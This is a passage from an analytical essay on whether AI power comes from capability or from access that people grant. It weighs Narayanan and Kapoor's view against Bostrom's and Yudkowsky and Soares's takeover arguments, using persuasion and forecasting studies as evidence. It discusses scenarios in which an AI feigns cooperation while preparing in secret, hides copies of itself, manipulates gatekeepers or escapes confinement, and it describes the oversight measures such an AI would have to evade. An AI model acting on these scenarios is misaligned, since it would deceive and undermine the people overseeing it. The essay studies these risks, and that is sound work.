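Here A is the agent's action, S is the later sensor reading, and I is the information each carries about the other, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the actions have completely predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent that can open or close 20 circuit breakers and see the state of each has 2²⁰ possible results, about a million, so its empowerment is 20 bits, while an agent that can only watch has zero.

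A superintelligence and a program that flips breakers at random have the same empowerment if they control the same 20 breakers and have the same sensors. Empowerment depends on what the agent's actions could bring about, not on whether the agent knows which action to choose. It therefore measures access, and is of little use for judging power without a measure of capability as well.

Other researchers draw these lines differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) classes running code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, and the agent's components and design as affordances. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) includes autonomy and tool use in capability, but also holds that the consequences depend on how organisations and markets embed the system. The claim that more capability means more risk needs evidence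 under the narrower definition, but is almost trivially true under definitions this broad, because they already count some access as capability.

### "Powerful AI", item by item

The most influential description of powerful AI comes from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It attributes six properties to "an AI model", but most of them partly describe how the model is deployed.

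| Item in the definition | Belongs to the model | Belongs to the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | All of it | Nothing |
| Has every interface a person working remotely has, including internet access | Skill in using the interfaces | The interfaces, the connection, and the accounts and money for ordering materials |
| Works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks | Ability to stay on course and to know when to ask | Permission to continue without approval |
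| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Ability to operate equipment and design more | Connections to the equipment, and factories to build the designs |
| Runs as millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Some of the speed, and how much computing each copy needs | The chips, the electricity and the decision to use them this way |
| The copies work separately or together | Ability to cooperate | Channels between the copies, and the division of tasks |

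Internet access is plainly on the deployment side, since anyone who unplugs the cable leaves the model exactly as it was.

Permission to work unsupervised for weeks is of little use to a model without the ability to work that long. METR's time horizons measure something close to this ability. A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours would still need somebody to give it the authority to act alone for that long. People can also leave a poor model alone for weeks, with poor results.

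The computing power to run millions of copies is harder to classify. It belongs to deployment, because a thief who ran a stolen copy on a few computers would have the same intelligence but a far smaller workforce. But Amodei says the copies could run on the resources used to train the model, so a developer able to train such a model already controls the hardware and needs no one to grant it anything new. The computing power would therefore come with training almost automatically, unless the company or a government decided otherwise.

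Of the six properties, only intelligence belongs entirely to the model. The definition is still reasonable, because a system with all six would be powerful on any account. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away. The main evidence is a decade of steady gains in cognitive skill as developers used more computing and more training tasks. AI's growing share of the work on its own successors is further evidence, but it is also mostly about what models will be able to do. A forecast of all six properties must also predict what companies will connect models to and permit them to do. Some of this is easy to predict, since companies already give models browsers and let them run code. It is much less certain that companies will let models order materials and direct experiments for weeks without approval. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor emphasize this gap between what models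 can do and what companies let them do.

Amodei summarises the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such people suddenly appeared somewhere. The comparison conveys the amount of talent well, but a country normally has territory, money and its own electricity supply, whereas the AI runs in a datacenter whose owner can cut the power.

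Amodei considers the objection that these geniuses would have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up research on robots, or build a fleet of them, and that plenty of people already act on behalf of somebody they have never met. This is a reasonable reply, but it goes further than the definition, under which the AI can control equipment through a computer that somebody may have connected to it. To take control, the AI would have to get past whoever is in charge of the equipment.

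### Three hard cases

Suppose a program proves theorems better than any mathematician but runs on a computer with no network. Morris and colleagues would rate it as superhuman and narrow. If people choose the theorems and the program can answer only "true" or "false", each answer carries one bit, and the program has hardly any way to influence what happens next. If it prints whole proofs, the effects could be enormous. For example, a proof might contain a fast method for breaking a cipher that banks rely on. But the power would go mostly to the people who read the proof and decided whether to publish it, warn the banks or use it to steal from them. To have much power of its own, the prover would have to choose what to reveal based on what its readers were likely to do. A narrow prover doesn't understand readers, though a general model with the same mathematical skill might.

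A trading program with modest abilities and a large account is nearly the opposite case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note the big difference between an AI adviser that can only recommend trades and one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars on its own. Suppose the program controls $10 billion and sells everything in an hour because of a faulty price feed. It could ruin its owner and drag down the market, even though any competent trader would have noticed the fault. It can easily cause a crash, because almost any reckless order would do, but it may be unable to make a profit. Carlsmith counts money as power because it helps with almost any aim, but this program can use its money only to trade. It has no authority to spend it on a newspaper or a politician, and it couldn't form such a plan anyway.

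The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a real case in which an AI tool had valuable access. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reports the exchange's account. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code.

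On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with an AI tool that Binance ran internally, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they launched the theft from the second developer's computer, using credentials stolen from the first. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. Binance froze about $2.85 billion, but it had to devise new procedures to revoke the authorisations the attackers had used, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

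The AI tool seems to have mattered because it was inside the company and could help someone reach other employees' systems. It did not plan any of this, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that it was especially clever. Only a few engineers had direct access to the wallets, so a route to them was more useful to the thieves than a brilliant model without one. The tool was weak on one part of authority, whose orders a system carries out, since it worked for people who had merely taken over an employee's computer. A more capable tool might have detected that something was wrong and refused. The four hours also show that a system can keep its authority after someone has decided to withdraw it.

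The Binance hack counts against the view that power comes only from what people grant. The hackers, whom the FBI links to North Korea, started with no access and gained it through months of deception and technical skill. No one at Binance meant to give it to them. If capable people can do this from outside, a system's owner does not fully control who has access. These hackers were human, and the argument that AI can take power it was not given depends mainly on whether a capable AI could do the same.

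### Power as a relation

All three cases suggest that power is a relation between a system and its surroundings. A system has power over an outcome if its access and authority allow some course of action that would produce the outcome, and it is capable of finding and following that course. The theorem prover is skilled but has almost no courses of action open to it, while the trading program can find only the crude ones among the many it has.

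Opening all 20 circuit breakers to black out the region takes no skill. Suppose the aim is to wreck a generator, and only one switching sequence in a million would do it before the automatic protection reacts. If the operators disconnect any program after five suspicious attempts, a program that chooses sequences at random has about one chance in 200,000. A program that understands the grid might succeed at the first attempt. Both programs have the same access, but only the second has any real power to wreck the generator. Capability therefore adds little power when an outcome is easy to cause and a great deal when it is hard, and most outcomes that anyone would deliberately aim at are hard to cause.

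People can reasonably call an isolated model powerful, just as they call an engine on a workbench powerful because it would move a heavy vehicle if somebody installed it. "Powerful" in this sense describes what the model would do in suitable surroundings, which is a property of the model. It doesn't mean that the model is already affecting anything, any more than the engine on the workbench is already moving a vehicle. But the comparison makes the view that power comes from deployment look stronger than it is, because a sufficiently capable model, unlike an engine, might find a way out of its isolation without anyone's help.

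Capability therefore still matters on the relational view. It determines which surroundings a system would be powerful in, and a general model would be powerful in far more of them than AlphaFold. It also determines how much a system can do with the access it has, and may determine how much access it needs. To cause a blackout, a weak model needs direct control of the breakers, a stronger one might manage with an ordinary office account at the utility, and a much stronger one might only need to talk to the right employee. Nobody knows how little access would be enough for a very capable model. It would need some, because a model whose outputs reach nobody and nothing has no power, however intelligent it is, but no developer has a reason to run a model like that.

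## The argument that people grant AI its power

Every model in practical use has some access, and somebody has to decide how much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people make this decision and can keep making it however capable the models become. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor, and they reject the picture of AI as a kind of new species that will determine its own future. Narayanan also discussed the choice between these two pictures on The Ezra Klein Show in October 2026.

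Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, and they replace it with "capability" and "power". They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to what Bales calls power-to. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but, unlike them, can alter the planet's climate, so the difference in power must come from knowledge and tools.

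The worry about AI is that as it becomes more capable it will also become more powerful, and that humans will then lose control of it. People who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make AI act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but would put most of the effort into keeping it from turning into power.

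Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan's summary of the argument on the podcast Hard Fork. He said that power is a property of both the AI system and the environment in which people deploy it, and that this environment "is something that we control". Many people who fear superintelligence could agree that power depends on the environment but would dispute that we control that environment.

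### The premises

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated the thesis in September of that year. Put as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. Deployment passes through many decisions by individuals, companies and governments, which give people the chance to shape a use or refuse it.
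3. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own technical design.
4. Therefore a jump in capability need not produce a jump in power.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the rate at which access grows with capability (dA/dC) to stay small, or at least under human control.

The conclusion that a jump in capability need not produce a jump in power is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. But they also conclude that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities develop and should focus on deployment. That advice needs a stronger conclusion, because if a jump in capability produced a jump in power one time in five, the argument would still be sound and the speed of development would matter a great deal.

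### From invention to diffusion

The essay divides AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, a person or company decides to use a product. In diffusion, organisations, laws and habits change to accommodate it. Self-driving vehicles are a good example because something different slows them at each stage.

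Today's AI models depend on neural networks, which researchers neglected for decades, partly because other ideas were in fashion and partly because the hardware was too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers still herd around popular ideas. They accept that AI might greatly speed up invention, but say their argument would still hold if it did.

Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop. Better technology lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data, which improves the technology. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours because losing a game harms no one. A car can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

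A haulage company that adopts a self-driving truck replaces only part of the driver's job. The essay quotes the researcher Karen Levy, who points out that truckers also keep food at the right temperature, inspect the vehicle twice a day, guard the goods, make repairs, and deal with customers and paperwork. The company has to give all of this work to somebody else before it can do without the driver.

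Diffusion also depends on regulators and the public. The self-driving company Cruise expanded aggressively, had worse safety results than its rival Waymo and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a large part of why it fell behind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note that self-driving cars still meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers. A better driving model does little to reduce that resistance.

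Electricity is the main historical precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

Early figures on chatbots fit the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The comparison with earlier technologies is uncertain, since a chatbot costs much less than a personal computer did and many people use one only occasionally.

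### Who decides on a deployment

The claim that AI has no effects until it is deployed is false if deployment means releasing a product. The isolated theorem prover could undermine a cipher that banks rely on even if nobody outside the laboratory used the prover, and a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research. If deployment covers every use, including tests and internal work, the claim is close to true by definition. It is also less reassuring, because a laboratory may use a model internally without involving any customer, regulator or court.

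Narayanan and Kapoor's best reason for trusting human decisions is that organisations usually extend access gradually, requiring a system to perform reliably where less is at stake before it can make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, and it will never be trusted with anything important.

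Organisations have had good reason to be cautious. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, describes an attempt by Narayanan's team to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can use it for those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing unpredictably on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The usual benchmarks don't distinguish these two cases. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

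A record of good behaviour is strong evidence that an AI system is not careless, but weaker evidence that it is not deceptive, because a system that behaved well only until it had more access would build up the same record. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but their answer makes the safety of gradual access depend on how well those methods work, not just on organisations' ordinary caution.

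People may also make no decision at all. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a switch that selects a model automatically, and use of the thinking models went up. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly present this as a sensible product improvement, but it also brought more capable models into people's work without most of them deciding anything. An electricity company would be in a similar position if its supplier updated the model behind the grid controls.

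Competition is another difficulty, and Narayanan and Kapoor give examples on both sides. Among self-driving companies, the careful one did best, and Uber had to sell a unit notorious for its lax safety culture. In social media, by contrast, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, the harms were hard to trace to any one product, and regulators acted slowly. A crash is easy to attribute to the car, so if most AI failures resemble crashes, organisations will quickly learn whom to trust with what. But the harms of an AI that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people would look more like those of social media. Some adopters will also be reckless, as the writer Scott Alexander has objected.

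### Limits outside the system

Narayanan's favourite example of an outside limit is drug testing. Clinical trials are the hard part of developing any treatment, including the cancer cures expected from superintelligence. They often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing makes patients respond faster. He also gives the example of the weather, which nobody will predict precisely a year ahead because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until they make any forecast unreliable.

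Some of these limits are firmer than others. No forecaster, however intelligent, can overcome chaos in the atmosphere. But the length of a clinical trial depends partly on biology and partly on rules, and a better model might choose drugs that fail less often or find measurements that show sooner whether a treatment works. Kapoor and colleagues themselves ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. So greater capability can overcome some limits that lie outside the system, with people's help or possibly without it.

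It can also be hard to tell whether a limit is outside the AI system. Narayanan uses software engineering as a leading indicator because programmers have adopted AI agents unusually quickly. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for it. AI mostly speeds up the writing and debugging, which was perhaps a third of the work before.

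A standard formula shows how much this matters. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at one third, coding ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.43 times as fast, and infinitely fast coding makes it 1.5 times as fast. On these numbers, a much better coding model would change little, as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

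But the result depends heavily on p. If AI could also do most of the deciding and delivering, so that p rose to 0.95, the same tenfold speedup would make the whole job nearly seven times as fast. Narayanan reports that AI isn't shrinking these parts of the work and may even be expanding them. No model could take over some of them, since a company may want a person to answer for what it sells. But working out what a customer needs and testing the code are cognitive tasks that a more capable model might do, so the bottleneck is partly a limit on capability, even though it looks like a limit on deployment.

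The guide says that many limits on AI systems "are (and should be)" external. The parenthesis adds a recommendation to the description. A law that keeps AI from prescribing drugs is outside the model, but it lasts only as long as legislators keep it. Narayanan acknowledges in the keynote that preventing irresponsible deployment will take hard work, policy and politics. Even if many limits are external, those that can be removed may be gone by the time a much more capable model arrives.

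### What could count against the thesis

Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new readers had misunderstood the paper. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against its thesis.

This is consistent and protects the thesis from a mistake common on both sides, but it is a little too strong. A new model would be relevant if it could do something that had counted as an outside limit, such as the deciding and delivering in software engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They planned to turn their agent-testing project into an early warning of when AI crosses the capability thresholds for transformative effects in different fields, and said that crossing them would put more strain on their claims.

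The clearest evidence against them would be rapid adoption in work where mistakes are dangerous. The essay lists the adoption rate as a key thing to watch, and in 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation allowed it. They have also predicted that the world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025, and that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

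AI's small effect on output so far is consistent with the view that people grant AI its power, but it fits a sudden takeoff about as well. There would be much stronger evidence against the view if a system obtained important access that nobody had given it and kept it after people tried to withdraw it, or if a system earned trust in minor tasks and abused it in major ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement as the most likely source of a surprise. The guide applies the thesis even to self-improving AI, but says in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, again giving self-improvement as the example. This condition makes the thesis easier to test but less reassuring about a fast takeoff, because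 people who expect one are predicting self-improvement.

The recommendations are harder to test than the predictions. If governments gave AI systems sweeping authority and regretted it, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say they had advised against it.

### Slow diffusion and limits that hold

Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic claim and a safety claim, and say that the arguments for them barely overlap. The economic claim is that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, so AI will transform the economy over decades. The safety claim is that people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't seem particularly hard.

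Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods of control mostly from older kinds of engineering. Like Stix and colleagues, they advise limiting a system's access to what its task requires. A company can also make the system's actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI can supervise more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put little faith in having a person approve every action, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to competitors that skip the approval.

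Someone could accept the economic claim and reject the safety claim. Transforming an economy requires millions of people to change how they work, whereas a catastrophe might require only one deployment. The guide distinguishes deployment from diffusion, since a company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people at once even if hardly any of them use it much. The economy would then change slowly, but a criminal may get the capability on the first day, and a hospital's slowness to adopt AI won't hinder him. Limits outside the system are also uneven, because the clinical trials a company needs to sell a medicine don't stop a murderer from using a poison.

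Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of materials. They expect the same defences to help against an AI that pursues its own aims.

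This is sensible, and few people on the other side would oppose it. But these defences come from decades of experience with human attackers. They would have to improve about as fast as the attacks do, and the organisations responsible for them are often the same slow adopters on whom the economic claim relies. If a water company takes fifteen years to make good use of AI, it may take just as long to protect itself from AI.

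Someone could also accept the safety claim and reject the economic one. Suppose offices and factories switch to AI within five years because the savings are enormous, but every system gets narrow permissions, insurers demand audits, and nobody connects a model to anything it could irreversibly damage. The economy would change very quickly, perhaps enough to count as a takeoff by Christiano's test, and people would still be in control. Regulators would have less time to learn from mistakes, so good limits would be harder to achieve than if AI spread slowly.

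### Rulers and physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar distinction with a different argument. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, May 2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that, by this definition, nobody was ever more intelligent than Stalin.

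Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract ideas, but then the most intelligent people, such as physicists, don't have the most power. Patel thinks real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills, but he says that training models to be good at tasks such as coding isn't closely related to producing such an AI.

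The example of Stalin is effective against simply equating intelligence with power, but less so against a definition that holds resources fixed. A ruler achieves more than a physicist partly because the ruler starts with an army and a treasury, so a fair comparison would start both from the same position. Patel's evidence also covers a narrow range of intelligence, since people differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from all of them. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, even though very few short people become professionals.

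Patel himself thinks that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Intelligent people make their society more productive because they cooperate and build on one another's work, even if they personally get little for it.

One reply to the essay, on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this point to argue against Patel. A developer can run thousands of nearly identical copies of a model, as many as its computers allow. Human groups have to combine people with different talents and aims, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. Each copy of the model could have a physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense, and all the copies could pursue the same goals. On this view, the right comparison for an advanced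 AI is a society like Trevithick's Britain, rather than Trevithick alone.

The reply is right that one inventor's poverty is poor evidence of what thousands of cooperating copies could do. The copies also might not need to earn one another's trust, which would remove an obstacle Patel emphasises. They would still need everyone else's trust, because banks, courts and armies would have no reason to obey them. Like Amodei's "country of geniuses", they would have to get access and authority from people, or seize both.

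Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary market competition, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. A firm can gain authority easily because the law already lets it own property, sign contracts and hire people. If firms run by AI sold better goods at lower prices, customers and investors would give them power one transaction at a time. People would have granted all of this power, but after some years they might find it nearly impossible to take back, because they would depend on those firms for most of what they need.

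Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He thinks policy can prevent it, and that people who treat it as inevitable are giving up before they have tried to stop it. Patel's forecast also assumes that people grant AI its power, but it challenges Narayanan's hope because people could grant far too much.

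## The argument that capable AI can take power it was not given

Patel and Narayanan disagree about how much power people will hand to AI, but both assume that AI's power will come from people handing it over. Two books argue that a sufficiently capable system could also take power for itself. They are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

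1. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to get more of it.
2. A capable enough system can turn its ability into money, influence over people, access to computers or new technology.
3. Each success makes the next one easier.
4. Therefore the access and authority that a system starts with do not limit the power it ends up with.

On this view, a model gains more access as it becomes more capable, whether or not anyone wants it to, and the isolated copy is harmless only while it stays isolated.

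### Why a system would want power, and how it might get it

Bostrom lists several things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. Bostrom doesn't assume that the AI is malicious or values power for its own sake.

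Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that something can help with a goal without being worth the effort. Controlling the universe would presumably help Grace find good romance, but seizing it would take so much effort and so many resources that the plan is laughable. Taking over may be easier for an AI, but it would have to be so much easier that it became the best plan. The premise that AI will want power therefore depends partly on the premise that it can get it. The first premise is much more plausible for small amounts of power, since a password or some extra computing time would help with many ordinary tasks and might take a capable agent almost no effort to get.

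Bostrom names six abilities that matter most for gaining power, and calls them superpowers when a system has them to an extreme degree.

| Ability | What it could bring an AI |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | All the other abilities |
| Strategy | Long-term plans that succeed against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, and gatekeepers who let it out |
| Hacking | Computers, money and a way out of confinement |
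| Technology research | Inventions that nobody else has |
| Economic productivity | Income to buy influence, services and hardware |

A system that was extremely good at one of these could use it to make up for weakness in the others. For example, a system that was good at hacking but bad at research could steal money and hire researchers. In Bostrom's main scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

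An AI with a large enough lead to dominate the world completely would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. In past technology races the runner-up was usually months or a few years behind, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A six-month lead would mean little in a takeoff that lasted decades, but if the takeoff lasted days, the leader would finish before the runner-up started. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, but Bostrom thinks an AI might lack the doubts, limited ambitions and internal disagreements that hold human governments back.

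Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which a fictional AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and gathers money and human helpers, but their argument doesn't depend on any particular route to power. Someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can be sure they will lose without knowing which moves will beat them. Refuting one takeover story therefore does little to show that humans would win.

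The result of a chess game against Stockfish can be easier to predict than the moves, but chess gives both players the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king and a pawn against a full set, it would lose to a competent amateur. An AI's access and authority are like its pieces, so the comparison helps only if the AI starts with enough of them or can gain more later.

The premise that each success makes the next one easier does a lot of the work here. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and at each step the AI keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught and shut down. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the AI caught with probability q, then

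Chance of completing a step = p / (p + q)

If p and q are equal, the AI completes each step half the time and all five about 3% of the time. If its first success, perhaps hiding a copy of itself, makes it nine times as likely to succeed as to get caught at every later step, its chance of completing all five rises to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but an AI that fails most of the time could still be very dangerous if its early successes made it hard to catch. Making more attempts or running more copies doesn't improve these odds if every attempt carries the same risk of discovery.

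Grace doubts that intelligence compounds like this against opponents who start with more of everything else. Whoever has more control today may well have even more tomorrow, because money and allies help to bring in more of both. But at the start this favours people, who have nearly all the money and allies. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the more intelligent side tends to gain even from a much weaker position, and Grace sees no good reason to believe it. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

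Grace, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes human dominance over other animals more to shared and accumulated knowledge than to individual intelligence. This is a good argument against expecting a lone machine with human-level ability to do much. It is less reassuring about today's models, which learn much of that knowledge before anyone uses them. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at both using this knowledge and coordinating.

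### Persuasion

An AI that can talk to people can ask them for whatever it lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which human limits would let AI pull far ahead, as it has in chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to think evolution brought humans anywhere near the limit of such abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, and isn't fixed by biology, so better AI can make people more capable too.

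Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a good chance against AI. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points agreement changed, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

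| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

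The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while they wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. They had told the AI to rely on information because this was the most effective of eight strategies tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in conversations between 76,977 people and 19 models. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

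AI can also get people to act. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

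These results count against the general claim that AI won't get far ahead of trained humans at such tasks. They don't refute the specific prediction, because giving a few pence to charity or signing a petition you already agree with is hardly acting against your own interests. The AI's effect on opinions also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

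A takeover might not need lasting changes of opinion, since an engineer has to connect a cable only once. But an average change of 13 points in opinions about public policy is weak evidence about whether an engineer would do that. An AI might contact a million people to find the one in a thousand who would help it, but it would need a way to reach them all, and many of the others might report it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging systems increasingly require users to prove who they are, and that few people will spend 14 minutes on such a conversation unless they are paid.

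### Forecasting and money

In July 2026, AI systems from three developers were statistically tied with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

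Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated them, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suggests that some AI systems may mostly copy market prices, since one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses in the comparison.

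Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running a new contest each season between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that actually occurred. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which is like giving 41% to an outcome that the professionals gave 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the latest season, like giving 49.9% instead of 50%, and this difference is far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more forecasters of mixed quality did not help.

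Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but the gap closed in about a year. They believe that trained teams are already close to the best accuracy anyone can achieve, so the bots should level off near their current accuracy. If the bots are clearly ahead by 2027, that belief was probably wrong. The bots are already much faster than human forecasters. De Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

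An AI could make money from its forecasts only if they were better than the market's. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, had relied heavily on market prices.

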